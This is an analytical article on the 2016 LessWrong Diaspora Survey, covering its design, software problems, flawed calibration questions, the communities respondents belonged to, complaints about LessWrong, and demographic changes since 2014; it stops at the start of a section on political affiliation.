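# The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey

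## How the survey was designed, run and published

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey was a volunteer-run online questionnaire for readers of LessWrong, a forum about human rationality, and for people who had moved from the forum to other places online. It ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents, according to the first part of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) by the LessWrong user ingres, who also went by Namespace and JD.

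LessWrong began in 2009 and grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and the economist Robin Hanson had both published. Yudkowsky's long series of essays there on probability, bias and clear thinking, known as the Sequences, became LessWrong's founding texts. By 2016 most of LessWrong's strongest writers had left, and many of its commenters had followed them. Scott Alexander, who had posted on LessWrong as Yvain, now had his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Others talked on Tumblr, Facebook, Reddit and chat channels, or met in person at local groups. Members called this scattered population the diaspora.

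Alexander's first survey of the community, in 2009, drew 166 responses. Later surveys drew 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013 and 1,503 in 2014. Nobody ran one in 2015. The 2016 survey drew about twice as many responses as the 2014 survey, which ingres took as a sign that the community had migrated rather than shrunk.

### Origin and roles

The project began as market research for FortForecast, a website ingres was planning for much the same audience as LessWrong. A collaborator named Eliot, who was working on a successor to the forum called LW 2.0, suggested that ingres take on the community survey as well. The 2016 edition therefore included many questions about what had gone wrong with LessWrong and what a replacement should look like. ingres later admitted forgetting to ask what was good about LessWrong.

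The survey was mainly the work of three people. ingres built the questionnaire in its new software, ran it with the FortForecast team (another volunteer supplied the physical servers) and analysed the answers. The LessWrong user Elo collected suggestions, wrote the announcement and recruited respondents. Alexander had written most of the questions for his 2014 survey, which was the basis for the new one. He took no part in the 2016 revision, but he endorsed the survey in a comment under the announcement, where he said that Elo had tried hard to involve him and that he had procrastinated.

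Elo (2016) had asked readers for new questions on 8 February in *Lesswrong Survey*. The pseudonymous writer gwern suggested a question about Roko's basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who did not help to create it. gwern also suggested splitting the cryonics question in two, so that respondents could say separately whether freezing the dead for later revival works in principle and whether it works as practised. Both ideas match questions in the final survey.

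ingres also changed the order. The third part of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) explains that the mental health questions moved nearer the front so that the answers could inform decisions about accessibility. A place near the front also meant more answers. Elo's announcement included a graph, from ingres's study of the 2014 data, of how responses fell as that questionnaire went on. Elo drew two lessons from it: people answer fewer questions towards the end, and they skip whatever takes effort. The least answered question in 2014 had asked for a link to a favourite LessWrong post. Next came the questions about finger length, for which the respondent had to find a ruler.

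### The run

Elo asked readers to pass the survey to friends who "might be less connected" but still moved in the same circles, and asked Alexander to share it with his own readers. The list of incoming links under the announcement, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey*, shows that a link also went up on 3 April on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for the movement that uses evidence to look for ways of doing the most good. As a small reward, LessWrong users customarily upvoted anyone who commented that they had taken the survey.

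The survey's sample was not random. Nobody had a list of the diaspora to draw from, and who heard about the survey depended on who shared it and where. One respondent had relatives over, "all semi-converts", and got the whole family to fill it in on one computer. Another asked whether the survey was meant for everyone, since the opening questions seemed to assume that respondents were American. The percentages describe the people who answered, and any claim about the wider community needs an argument that those people resemble it.

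The survey software caused problems from the start. During testing, some users saw question titles with no questions under them and a false message that the database was down. The announcement told them to clear the survey and start again, repeatedly if necessary. Later, a respondent who left the computer for a while lost about 100 answers when the session expired. The software did not require a login, so it used the browser session to link a person's answers. Saving progress did require creating a login, and some people who saved never came back.

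The announced time was 25 minutes, but the median was 39.8 minutes and the mean was 102. ingres added the times up to nearly 2,850 hours, but called that figure "very naive" in a footnote, since the clock ran from opening the survey to submitting it. Someone who started on Monday and finished on Thursday would add three days to the total. Dividing the total by the mean gives 1,674 timed surveys, so it covers only 54% of the 3,083. If each of those 1,674 people had taken the median time, the total would be about 1,110 hours, which is probably closer to the truth.

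ingres planted a few decoys to catch people who tick everything. FortForecast itself, a site that did not yet exist, stood in the list of communities. "Bayesed And Confused" sat among the blogs and "Synthesis" among the stories. Only four of the 1,950 people who answered the question about communities claimed to be active on FortForecast, so indiscriminate ticking does not seem to have been much of a problem there. The decoys were not easy to spot, either: as a comment under the third part of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* points out, a respondent would have had to search the web to be sure that Synthesis was not a real story. Another trap misfired. ingres had added "bug rights" to the list of charitable causes as a joke option, and four people reported giving a total of $1,083 to it.

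The survey also included an attention check from earlier surveys, which asked for the probability that a fair coin comes up heads. The published mean was 49.82%, so ingres had evidently left in the few wrong answers. The mean and spread are close to what they would be if about six of the 1,604 people who answered had typed 0.5 instead of 50 into a box that expected a percentage.

### Blank answers and the two kinds of percentage

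A large part of the survey is blank. The counts below come from adding up the published answers to each question.

| Question | Answers | Share of 3,083 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex assigned at birth | about 2,420 | 78% |
| How the respondent uses LessWrong | 2,058 | 67% |
| Communities where the respondent is active | 1,950 | 63% |
| Whether the respondent knows what effective altruism is | 1,750 | 57% |
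| Interest in politics | 1,692 | 55% |
| Disaster most likely to kill over 90% of humanity by 2100 | about 1,580 | 51% |

Most of the decline in responses came from people quitting the survey. Some came from people skipping questions, since at least 170 of those who answered the question about effective altruism did not name a disaster.

The first results file calculated percentages out of all respondents, including those who left a question blank. It gave the sex of respondents as 66% male, 12% female and 22% unknown. A reader complained that this made the actual ratio hard to see, and ingres soon published versions without the blanks, which are labelled null entries in the files. Among those who answered the question, 83.5% were male and 16.2% female.

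The analysis posts base some percentages on all responses and others only on those who answered the question. Either method is defensible if used consistently. In the fourth post, ingres reported that 595 people, or 19.4%, rated their interest in politics at 4 out of 5. That percentage is based on 3,070 responses, which is all of them except 13 that ingres had filtered out. Among the 1,692 people who answered the question, the figure is 35.2%. A few lines later, the share of registered Democrats excludes blanks. The first post also mixes the two methods, basing its percentages for sex on those who answered and its percentages for employment status on all 3,083 responses. Two percentages from the same post may therefore describe different populations.

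Unanswered questions also complicate comparisons with the 2014 survey, including the claim that turnout doubled. About 99% of respondents gave their sex in 2014, but more than a fifth left that question blank in 2016, although it came near the start. The 2014 survey was a single long form, whereas the 2016 software spread the questions over many pages and evidently kept the answers of people who left partway. Anyone who lost a session and started again may appear twice. The number of respondents who gave their sex grew by about 62%. The 1,674 timed surveys are probably the finished ones, in which case the number of finished surveys rose by only 11% from 1,503 in 2014.

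On a few questions, a blank counted as an answer. Respondents were supposed to leave the box empty if they thought the Singularity (a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes technological change extremely fast) was too unlikely to give a date for, or if they thought automation would never cause mass unemployment. But people who had no opinion or had already quit the survey also left those boxes empty. One respondent objected that "my lack of opinion gets interpreted as a particular opinion." ingres agreed and advised whoever ran the next survey to treat a blank as no answer.

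That advice was part of a longer list of fixes, many of them suggested by respondents. The income question had not specified before or after tax, and the Singularity question had not defined the Singularity. The question about children did not account for pregnancy. One pregnant woman, commenting under *Lesswrong 2016 Survey*, settled on "one" child and "uncertain" about more, though she could have defended "zero" and "yes".

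### The calibration questions

The worst design fault was in the calibration questions, which are meant to test how accurately people judge their own knowledge. A respondent answers a factual question and then states the probability that the answer is right. Well-calibrated people are right about 70% of the time when they claim 70% confidence, however many facts they know.

Several questions asked for a number, such as the size of a soccer ball, but as first published did not specify how close an answer had to be. Alexander suggested adding a margin of error, but ingres replied that the software would not allow changes to the answers mid-survey, and proposed judging confidence afterwards against "a sane range of values". Alexander answered that the whole problem was that the range was unstated.

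His example was the birth of Genghis Khan. Suppose you know only that it fell between 1100 and 1200, with every year equally likely, and you guess 1150. If only the exact year counts, your chance of being right is about 1%. If anything within five years counts, it is about 10%, and if anything within fifty years counts, it is 100%. For a margin of *w* years either side, the right confidence is about 2*w*/100, up to a limit of 1. Your knowledge is the same in every case. Without *w* there is no correct figure to report, so an analyst who picks *w* later can make the same person look badly overconfident or underconfident.

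Alexander advised ingres to fix the questions and throw out the answers received so far, though he said they might be usable as estimates of the chance of being exactly right. ingres agreed, then found that the question text could be edited after all. By the evening of 25 March, a day after the survey opened, ingres had added a range to the questions that needed one. Questions like "which is heavier" stayed the same, since someone with no idea should say 50%. ingres kept the early answers and promised to control for them in the analysis.

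That analysis was never published, because ingres gave up after spending many hours trying to get the calibration answers into a readable format, as the fourth post reported. Outsiders could not easily have made the promised correction either. Elo had announced that the public data would have no datestamps and that its rows would be shuffled, so nobody working from that file alone could tell a first-day answer from a later one.

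Another LessWrong user, Houshalter, took on the job and scored each answer as right or wrong. Houshalter found that respondents differed in how confident they were, but hardly at all in their chances of getting a given question right. A reader noted that in one of the graphs, accuracy stayed flat as average confidence rose. If that holds up, a respondent's confidence was almost useless for predicting whether they knew more than the others.

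However, it rests on a small set of questions, at least one of which was ambiguous. Respondents had to say how many denominations of US currency Alexander Hamilton "appears" on. The official answer counted every note ever printed, but several readers had taken the present tense to mean notes printed now. They could have been right to be confident and still been marked wrong. Readers also thought it wasteful to mark numerical answers only as right or wrong instead of measuring how far off they were.

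Three thousand respondents do not make up for having only a handful of trivia questions, because a calibration test samples questions as well as people. If the obvious guess on one question happens to be correct, a thousand people who all make that guess with modest confidence will look underconfident as a group. Alexander ran into this problem when he analyzed an earlier survey's ten calibration questions one at a time.

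### Publication and reuse

ingres had raw results online by 2 May, the day after the survey closed. They were rough. The PDF was missing 23 responses, and the reporting tool had failed on every question with a numerical answer. ingres wrote a new tool that same day and released corrected files on 3 May. Four analysis posts followed, the first of them later in the month:

- survey statistics and demographics
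- use of LessWrong, ideas for a successor, and the diaspora
- mental health, the basilisk, blogs and media
- politics, calibration and probability, the future, charity and effective altruism

ingres published the analysis code, which ran to over four thousand lines of Python by the time of the first post, along with the free-text answers about LessWrong's faults and what might bring people back. The copyright status of the questionnaire had been unclear, so ingres and Alexander released their respective parts under a Creative Commons licence. The public dataset included individual answers only from respondents who had agreed to this, and left out IP addresses and answers to questions marked private.

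The openness led to corrections. One reader found a group of respondents with an average age of 2.4. The same reader noticed that the files showed nobody saying yes to genetically improving their child, though the reader remembered saying yes. ingres never found the bug, but worked out the true count, 1,100, by hand. Under the first post, a commenter passed on an anonymous friend's claim that every transgender respondent was bisexual, and a reader used the public file to refute it. ingres also fixed an arithmetic error in that post's sex ratio for LessWrong members.

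The most substantial outside use of the survey was *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, by the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research into preserving brains after death. The foundation counted 2,565 respondents, of whom 47 had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. The corresponding figures from ingres were 3,083 and 48.

The difference probably arose because the foundation used the public dataset, which left out anyone who had not opted in, though the foundation does not explain its total. A random loss of 17% of respondents should have removed about eight of the 48 sign-ups, but only one is missing. Most of the 518 absent respondents had probably quit before they reached the cryonics question, perhaps without ever saying whether their answers could be public.

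The foundation estimated that cryonics sign-ups were around 50,000 times as common among respondents as among people worldwide, about 2,500 of whom had signed up. That estimate is consistent with dividing by all 2,565 respondents, including those who left the question blank. Among the 1,654 people who answered ingres's version of the question, 2.9% had signed up, which would make the ratio about 85,000. Both ratios are far above the norm, but committed cryonicists may also have been more likely than most people to finish a long survey that asked about cryonics.

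The foundation also scored interest in cryonics from 0 to 5 and compared groups. People who worked with computers were more interested, and people in biology and neuroscience were less interested. Higher earners were slightly less interested, but the strength of this result depended on the method. The ordinary correlation with income was −0.045 and could easily be chance (p = 0.14), while the rank correlation was −0.13 and was unlikely to be chance. The ranking by country is less reliable because the top three, India, Israel and Russia, had only 24, 29 and 57 respondents in the full survey.

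## Which communities respondents belonged to, and what they wanted from LessWrong

By spring 2016 far more of the survey's respondents were active on Slate Star Codex than on LessWrong itself. ingres gave them a list of communities and let them tick as many as applied. These were the largest:

| Community | Active members | Share of all records | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
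| LessWrong | 353 | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
| r/rational | 274 | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| r/slatestarcodex | 244 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| r/HPMOR | 230 | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Private rationalist groups | 192 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| LessWrong Facebook group | 171 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Rationalist Facebook | 150 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

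ingres published only the first percentage, which includes people who had quit before they reached the question. The second, based on the 1,950 who answered, gives a better idea of each community's reach.

Hacker News is a technology forum with no formal tie to LessWrong, and the names beginning with "r/" are forums on Reddit. r/HPMOR is for readers of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction story by Yudkowsky. The story ended in 2015, and ingres had expected the forum to be dead by the time of the survey. The chat channels were small, with 76 people active on LessWrong's main channel and 55 on its Slack.

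ingres pointed out that Slate Star Codex had more active members than LessWrong and Tumblr combined, and predicted that Tumblr would have a large lead over LessWrong by 2017. At the time they were three people apart.

### Readers and members

In a later question, respondents reported how often they read various blogs, and here the gap was wider. Of those who answered, 63.7% read Slate Star Codex regularly and 13.4% read LessWrong regularly. Ozy Frantz's blog Thing of Things, Yudkowsky's Facebook page and the Tumblr blog The Unit of Caring also had more regular readers than LessWrong. But about half of respondents still read LessWrong at least sometimes, compared with 79% for Slate Star Codex.

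Slate Star Codex had more regular readers (1,137) than active members (832), as you would expect of a blog that many people read without commenting. But LessWrong had 353 active members and only 239 regular readers. Some of those active members may have skipped the blog question, but others must have considered themselves active on a site they did not read regularly. Respondents evidently understood "active" in different ways, so the table is a rough guide to where people felt they belonged and a poor measure of traffic.

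Of those who answered, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong itself in the past year. ingres called this "a pretty damning portrait" of the site's vitality. Only 87 people had commented more than once a month. 54.4% said they read the forum but had never registered an account, up 19.3 percentage points from 2014.

Both figures look worse than they are, because the survey went out to people who had left LessWrong and to others who had never used it. A low rate of commenting was likely whatever the state of the forum. Most readers of a healthy site don't comment much either. In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017), 99 of 5,335 readers, or 1.9%, commented at least once a week. The closest comparable figure for LessWrong in 2016 was 1.2%, for people who commented more than once a week. Better evidence of LessWrong's decline comes from the EA Forum's history of the site, according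 to which activity by 2015 was a fraction of its peak.

Of those who answered, 7.5% went to LessWrong meetups regularly and another 19.5% had been once or a few times. About 20% lived with other LessWrong people or spent time with them in everyday life. About 6% had been in a relationship with someone they met through the community.

### The people who never left

When asked whether they would consider rejoining LessWrong, 668 people chose "I never left", nearly twice as many as were active there. This immediately puzzled readers.

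ingres thought they had taken the question to be about the community, not the website, and checked the overlap with meetups. In the unfiltered data, 354 people were active on LessWrong, 216 were active in meetups and 77 were both, so 354 + 216 − 77 = 493 people were active in at least one. That leaves 175 of the 668, about a quarter, whom ingres could not account for.

A quarter is the minimum, because the subtraction assumes that all 493 said they had never left, and some of them may have given another answer or none. Silent readers could explain most of the discrepancy. Nearly 900 respondents read LessWrong at least sometimes, and someone who had read it for years without commenting could reasonably say they had never left and still not tick it as a place where they were active.

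The question about rejoining LessWrong also had no option for people who had never been part of it. A Slate Star Codex reader who had hardly visited the forum had to choose between yes, no and never having left, or skip the question.

### Had the community moved or shrunk?

ingres took the doubled turnout to mean that the community was "alive and kicking" but no longer on LessWrong. This is plausible, but the total is weak evidence for it, because the organisers had changed whom they invited. The 2014 survey was for LessWrong, whereas in 2016 Elo had also sought out members' friends and Alexander's readers.

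Slate Star Codex held its own survey in 2014, which drew 649 responses. LessWrong's survey that year drew 1,503, for a total of 2,152 minus the number of people who took both. A combined survey in 2014 might therefore have drawn well over 1,503 responses from the same community. The 3,083 records from 2016 are still an increase over that combined total, but many of them belong to people who gave up early.

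It's more informative to look at who the extra respondents were. ingres published the change in each percentage since 2014, which is enough to recover approximate numbers for that year:

| Group | 2014 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read LessWrong without an account | about 530 | 1,125 | +113% |
| Had never heard of the Sequences | about 110 | 217 | +103% |
| Saw LessWrong people "all the time" | about 110 | 161 | +43% |
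| Had read all or almost all of the Sequences | about 430 | 491 | +15% |
| Attended meetups regularly | about 150 | 160 | +4% |
| Had ever posted or commented on LessWrong | about 730 | 671 | −8% |

The growth was mostly among people less involved with LessWrong. The number who had never heard of its founding texts doubled, while the number who had read nearly all of them rose by 15%. Slightly fewer people than in 2014 had ever written anything on the forum. The 2016 numbers are probably too low, because about a third of respondents skipped these questions, which almost everyone had answered in 2014. Even so, there is no evidence here that the number of committed members had doubled.

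It doesn't suggest a collapse either. If most of LessWrong's old contributors had lost interest altogether, a survey would have had trouble finding nearly as many of them as it did two years earlier. I would read the figures differently if they tracked the same individuals from one survey to the next, but they can't separate old members who stayed from new ones who replaced them. The survey was also unlikely to reach people who had left LessWrong and joined nothing else, so it would tend to miss the people whose departure would count as shrinkage.

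The word "migration" also doesn't fit the 241 respondents (11.7% of those who answered) who discovered LessWrong through Slate Star Codex, which is part of the diaspora.

Later surveys give a better idea of how much turnout depends on promotion:

| Survey | Responses |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3,083 |
| 2017 | about 300 |
| 2020 | 61 |
| 2022 | 186 |
| 2023 | 558 |
| 2024 | 279 |

Survey turnout fell by about 90% between spring 2016 and autumn 2017, but the community probably didn't shrink that much, since the separate Slate Star Codex survey drew about 5,500 responses in early 2017. ingres also ran LessWrong's 2017 survey, and in October of that year published "HOWTO: Screw Up The LessWrong Survey and Bring Great Shame To Your Family", as listed in LessWrong's *Surveys*. The 2020 survey was a small demographic questionnaire by another user, B Jacobs.

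The LessWrong user Screwtape has run the survey since 2022. Screwtape (2023) reports in *2022 Survey Results* that 172 of that year's 186 responses arrived in the first week and only four in the last two. For the next survey, Screwtape experimented with having it advertised in one place at a time and tracked the responses over the following day or two. Screwtape (2024) reports in *2023 Survey Results* that responses came in "hills and valleys" and that the total tripled.

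In 2024 Screwtape had a busy December and put less effort into promotion, and turnout halved. Nearly all of the loss was among newcomers. Respondents who said they had not taken an earlier survey dropped from 349 to 119, while those who had taken one dropped only from 166 to 140. This is much the same pattern as in 2016, in reverse. Promotion affects how many peripheral people take part much more than how many regulars do.

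LessWrong had by then relaunched and recovered, yet it was drawing far fewer survey responses than in 2016, when the forum was moribund. Screwtape opened another survey in December 2025, but LessWrong's list of survey posts, which runs to February 2026, has no results for it.

Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, had steadier survey turnout than LessWrong. Their surveys drew about 8,000 responses a year from 2018 to 2020, and 5,975 people took the latest one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025). Screwtape suggested that this is partly because every Astral Codex Ten subscriber gets an email about the survey, while LessWrong's readers are more scattered and may not read the same parts of the site.

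### What people disliked about LessWrong

The survey asked respondents to describe, in their own words, the problems with LessWrong's philosophy and community, both at its peak and at the time of the survey. The answers are one-sided because ingres forgot to ask what was good about the site.

ingres read the answers about LessWrong's peak and sorted them into categories. The commonest philosophical complaint was narrow scholarship, with 20 mentions, followed by arrogance with 16. Too much theory and a lack of rigour had 14 each. Another 10 people complained that LessWrong reinvented ideas that others had already worked out, and 10 called it a personality cult. Thirteen said that nothing was wrong.

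Complaints about the community were even more scattered. Twelve people found it unwelcoming and 12 thought it too theoretical. Eleven complained of groupthink, while 10 thought members were too contrarian. Nine said it was too hard to find things on the site.

These are very small numbers for a survey of 3,083 people. ingres, who sorted all the answers alone, warned that laziness and "my personal political biases" could have affected the categories, and advised anyone interested to read the original answers. One reader who did so found a complaint about Roko's basilisk in the category for too little discussion of the basilisk. ingres had swapped it with another answer, so the totals were not affected.

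ingres didn't tally the complaints about LessWrong in 2016. By eye, they were much the same, with many more people saying that the site was dead. More people also complained about effective altruism or said the left had taken over.

Another reader looked through the data for a typical complainer and did not find one. People who had both read and commented on LessWrong had more complaints on average than everyone else, but different complaints were not strongly correlated. Experienced users were more bothered by jargon and less bothered by the focus on AI. The reader had run no formal tests, but if the impression is right, there was no single group of unhappy users for a new site to win back.

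### What they wanted from a successor

Respondents also said whether a successor should have more, less or the same amount of various things. The most popular changes were more testing of ideas against data (78.3%) and more attention to outside sources (70.9%). Smaller majorities wanted more involvement from experts (55.6%), more real-world action (53.8%) and more focus on self-improvement (50.7%).

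ingres summed this up as a wish for a more practical, social and empirical LessWrong with tighter academic rigour and less about AI. Part of that goes further than the numbers. Only 31.9% wanted the site to be more academic, and 56.3% wanted no change. A slight majority also wanted it to be as social as before, though few wanted it to be less so. On politics, the people who wanted more and the people who wanted less nearly cancelled out.

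The questions also made it easy to ask for improvements, because respondents didn't have to say what they would give up or do themselves. They could tick a box for more testing of ideas without offering to run the tests. ingres recognised that rigour takes a lot of effort, that it "is not fun" for most people, and that few will do it unpaid. LessWrong would have to find a way to do real investigation if it wanted to get beyond discussion.

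Excluding the 668 who said they had never left, 978 people answered the question about rejoining LessWrong. Of these, 57% said they would consider it, 21% said they would under certain conditions, and 22% said no. The 57% may overstate how many would return, because LessWrong had stayed open and anyone willing to return unconditionally could already have done so.

ingres found a simple explanation in the conditions people wrote down. They needed something worth reading, and LessWrong no longer had enough of it. Better software or cleverer design would not make up for that. In ingres's view Alexander was the person best placed to reunite the diaspora, perhaps by publishing guest posts on Slate Star Codex, but he would need a team because he was so busy. As for LessWrong, reviving a site so far gone amounted to founding it again, and volunteers should ask themselves whether they could have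 founded it in the first place.

### The relaunch

The relaunch was partly under way before the survey. Vaniver, a LessWrong moderator, had written a post about a "Lesswrong 2.0" in 2015 and then taken on organising improvements. In the discussions of 2016 and 2017 he became the site's "benevolent dictator for life", according to LessWrong's wiki, and brought in Oliver Habryka to form a team.

One argument for reviving LessWrong was that the diaspora had no common conversation. When everyone read LessWrong, writers could build on arguments they assumed their readers knew. Good writing still appeared on separate blogs, but no single place remained where people could be expected to have seen it. But commenters pointed out that successful bloggers liked their independence. Reposting everything on LessWrong could also hurt a small blog, since search engines might rank the copy above the original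 and readers would have less reason to visit the author's site.

Others were more worried about the software. Moderators could delete comments and ban accounts, but they could not undo votes from the fake accounts that one user kept creating. A programmer who tried to add a page where moderators could see who had voted on a comment spent four to six hours working out the code, guessed that the job would take another 10 to 15, and gave up.

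Vaniver explained in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) that Habryka did most of the work on the new site. It went into open beta on 20 September 2017 with a new codebase and a copy of the old site's posts. ingres had posted the 2017 survey on 13 September, and the relaunch announcements followed on LessWrong two days later.

There is little evidence that the team used the 2016 results. ingres meant them to be useful, and the outline of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* included a section on "What it all means for LW 2.0". But in *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the team named as its influences Yudkowsky's original principles for the community and Arbital, an earlier project for explaining and discussing ideas online. The plans included a voting system that gave more weight to users upvoted by other trusted users, and tools for spotting vote manipulation. These plans addressed the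 moderators' complaints more directly than they addressed respondents' calls for outside scholarship and tests of ideas.

Screwtape's surveys, which came later, include questions from the LessWrong team, though Screwtape only assumes that the team uses the answers to improve the site.

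## Who the respondents were, and how they compared with 2014

The typical respondent in 2016 was a white American man in his twenties with a university degree, much as in 2014. The 2016 percentages below leave out people who skipped the question. The 2014 percentages include them, but this makes little difference because so few people skipped these questions that year.

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
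| Mean age | 27.7 | 28.1 |
| Median age | 26 | 26 |
| Female at birth | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| United States | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| Profession: practical computing | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| Profession: AI | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| High school as highest credential | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 65% | 62% |
| PhD | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Bisexual | 14.4% | 18.4% |
| Prefer polyamorous relationships | 15.1% | 18.2% |
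| No children | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Seventy-nine people gave their profession as AI, 681 as practical computing and 150 as engineering. There were 80 East Asian respondents, 60 from the Indian subcontinent and 12 who were black. A reader of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* wondered why the Asian share was so low compared with science and technology in general. Another replied that about 30% of respondents came from Europe, where few East Asians live.

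The education figures are rough outside the United States. Australian readers complained that the options didn't cover technical certificates or the honours year between a bachelor's degree and a master's. One had ticked "2 year degree" for a one-year course.

### Changes that came from misprints

The table's 2014 figure for childlessness differs from the one ingres used because it corrects a misprint in the 2014 results, which gave 1,317 childless respondents out of 1,503 as 81.6% instead of 87.6%. Using the misprinted figure, ingres reported that the share of respondents with no children had risen by 5.4 percentage points, found this hard to reconcile with the rise in people living with partners or children, and was "not sure how to investigate." With the corrected figure, the share barely changed.

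Two other reported changes have the same cause. The 2014 results listed 122 self-employed people as 5.8% instead of 8.1%, which accounts for more than half of the 4.2-point rise that ingres reported. They also listed 35 people in business as 4.0% instead of 2.3%, so ingres reported a small fall in business as a profession when there had been a small rise.

### Why the share of women rose

The share of women rose from 11.9% to 16.2%, and the rise isn't due to a misprint. ingres suspected that it came from surveying the diaspora, whose communities might have more women than LessWrong itself. To test this, ingres counted the respondents who were active on LessWrong or at its meetups, and found 66 women and 425 men.

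The first version of the post calculated the share of women by dividing 66 women by 425 men. The result, 15.5%, was so close to the overall 16.2% that ingres declared the hypothesis "out". The correct share is 66/(66 + 425), or 13.4%. The corrected *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* changes the verdict to "Well, maybe" and notes the mistake in a footnote.

It is more useful to compare LessWrong's active members with everyone else. ingres didn't publish that comparison, but it can be calculated from the totals. Of the 2,414 people who gave their sex as male or female, 393 were women. Excluding LessWrong's active members leaves 327 women among 1,923 people, or 17.0%. That is 3.6 points higher than the share among active members, which is consistent with the hypothesis. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the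 time.

This comparison is only suggestive, because "everyone else" is not the same as the diaspora. Only 1,950 people answered the question about communities, so at least 464 of the 1,923 gave their sex but not where they were active. Some of them were probably LessWrong members who quit the survey before that question. If those members were disproportionately women, the true gap is smaller than 3.6 points, and if they were mostly men, it is larger.

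If the numbers are taken at face value, the gap can't explain the whole rise either, because the 2014 share of about 12% was lower than the share in either 2016 group (13.4% and 17.0%). However, the LessWrong group had only 491 people, so its share has a margin of error of about three points. The proportion of women in the core could have been the same in both years, with newcomers supplying the entire increase, or it could have risen somewhat.

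Cisgender women made up 10.0% of respondents in 2014 and 13.3% in 2016. In Screwtape's 2023 survey, which was again for LessWrong's own users, about 10% of respondents were women, which fits the recruitment explanation. But that was seven years after the 2016 survey, and the site had relaunched in between, so its readership might have changed anyway.

### Changed people or changed recruitment

The same difficulty affects every comparison with 2014. A survey percentage is an average across the groups who took part, weighted by their size, so it can change because the people in those groups changed or because the groups' relative sizes did. Suppose that 10% of regulars and 20% of occasional readers are women. A sample with equal numbers of each is 15% women, and one with three occasional readers for every regular is 17.5% women, even though the percentage in each group is the same.

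An analyst can't even say that the population changed between the surveys, because neither used a random sample of a known population and the 2016 survey went out to a wider circle. A significance test doesn't solve this, because it only accounts for chance variation between samples drawn in the same way. Three thousand responses make that variation small, but they don't correct for a change in who heard of the survey.

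ingres knew this and repeatedly offered "new survey entrants" as an alternative explanation, for instance for the fall in academic credentials and for the drop in the share of people who planned to have more children (from about 37% to 31%). It would have helped to compare the people who had also taken the 2014 survey with the newcomers. If the regulars had given much the same answers as before, recruitment would have been the likelier cause.

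Changes to the questions are a third possible explanation for the differences from 2014. In 2014, "asexual" was one of the options for sexual orientation, and 3.9% chose it. The 2016 survey made it a separate yes-or-no question, and 7.4% said yes. Alexander had already written in the 2014 results that the question had probably "vastly undercounted" asexual readers because they had to choose between asexuality and an orientation. The change also makes the 2016 figures for the other orientations hard to compare with 2014, since people who would have chosen "asexual" had to pick something else.

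### Gender identity

In 2016, 76% of respondents were cisgender men, down from 82.8% in 2014. The share of transgender women rose from 1.6% to 2.7%, and that of transgender men from 0.3% to 1%. The share who chose "other" rose from 4.3% to 6.5% (156 people). Transgender respondents were younger than average, and a reader calculated a mean age of about 23 for both the women and the men.

"Other" had a box to write in, and ingres sorted all 156 answers by hand:

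| Answer | Count |
|---|---|
| Nonbinary | 55 |
| Agender | 35 |
| Male | 21 |
| Undecided | 10 |
| Objection that gender is binary | 7 |
| Refusal | 7 |
| Female | 6 |
| Objection that gender doesn't exist | 6 |
| Esoteric | 6 |
| In the process of transitioning | 2 |
| Male-to-female | 1 |

The esoteric answers included "spiderman" and "Attack Helocopter", the latter an internet joke used to mock nonbinary people. According to one reader, many of those who wrote "male" added in protest that they didn't believe in other genders.

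ingres counted 90 valid answers (the nonbinary and agender ones), or 96 with the esoteric ones. Dividing 90 by all 3,083 respondents gave 2.9%, and ingres concluded that this group was smaller than the group of transgender men and women by most of a percentage point. But the figures for transgender respondents left out blanks. The counts are 90 nonbinary or agender people and 88 transgender men and women, so the groups were practically the same size, at about 3.7% each of those who answered.

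Nobody sorted the 64 "other" answers from 2014 in the same way. ingres was willing to bet that the share of genuine nonbinary answers had gone up, which is plausible, but the rise in "other" answers from 4.3% to 6.5% could partly or entirely reflect more jokes and protests.

### The missing students

ingres called the fall in students the "most interesting result" on employment. The published share went from 36.8% to 31.4%, a drop of 5.4 points.

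Students made up 31.4% of respondents in 2016 (968 of 3,083) and 36.8% in 2014 (553 of 1,503). Both totals include people who left the question blank. The published 2014 answers add up to 1,490, so at most 13 people did so that year, and excluding them raises the 2014 share only to 37.1%.

Respondents in 2016 could choose more than one kind of work, so the total of 3,040 selections doesn't show how many people answered the question. About 2,310 people answered the question about education, and if a similar number answered this one, 42% of them were students. The share of students would have fallen since 2014 only if more than 2,600 people had answered. It probably didn't fall, since only about 2,420 answered even the question about sex.

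So the figures don't support a fall, but they aren't enough to establish a five-point rise either. Respondents gave roughly one answer each in 2014 and about 1.3 each in 2016. A student with a part-time job could tick both boxes in 2016 but presumably had to choose one in 2014, and some would have chosen the job. The individual responses from 2016 would show how many students also ticked some kind of work.

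The rest of the profile gives no reason to expect fewer students. The median age was unchanged, and the share of respondents whose highest credential was from high school rose by 3.6 percentage points. You'd expect that share to fall if a large group had graduated and gone to work.

### Political affiliation

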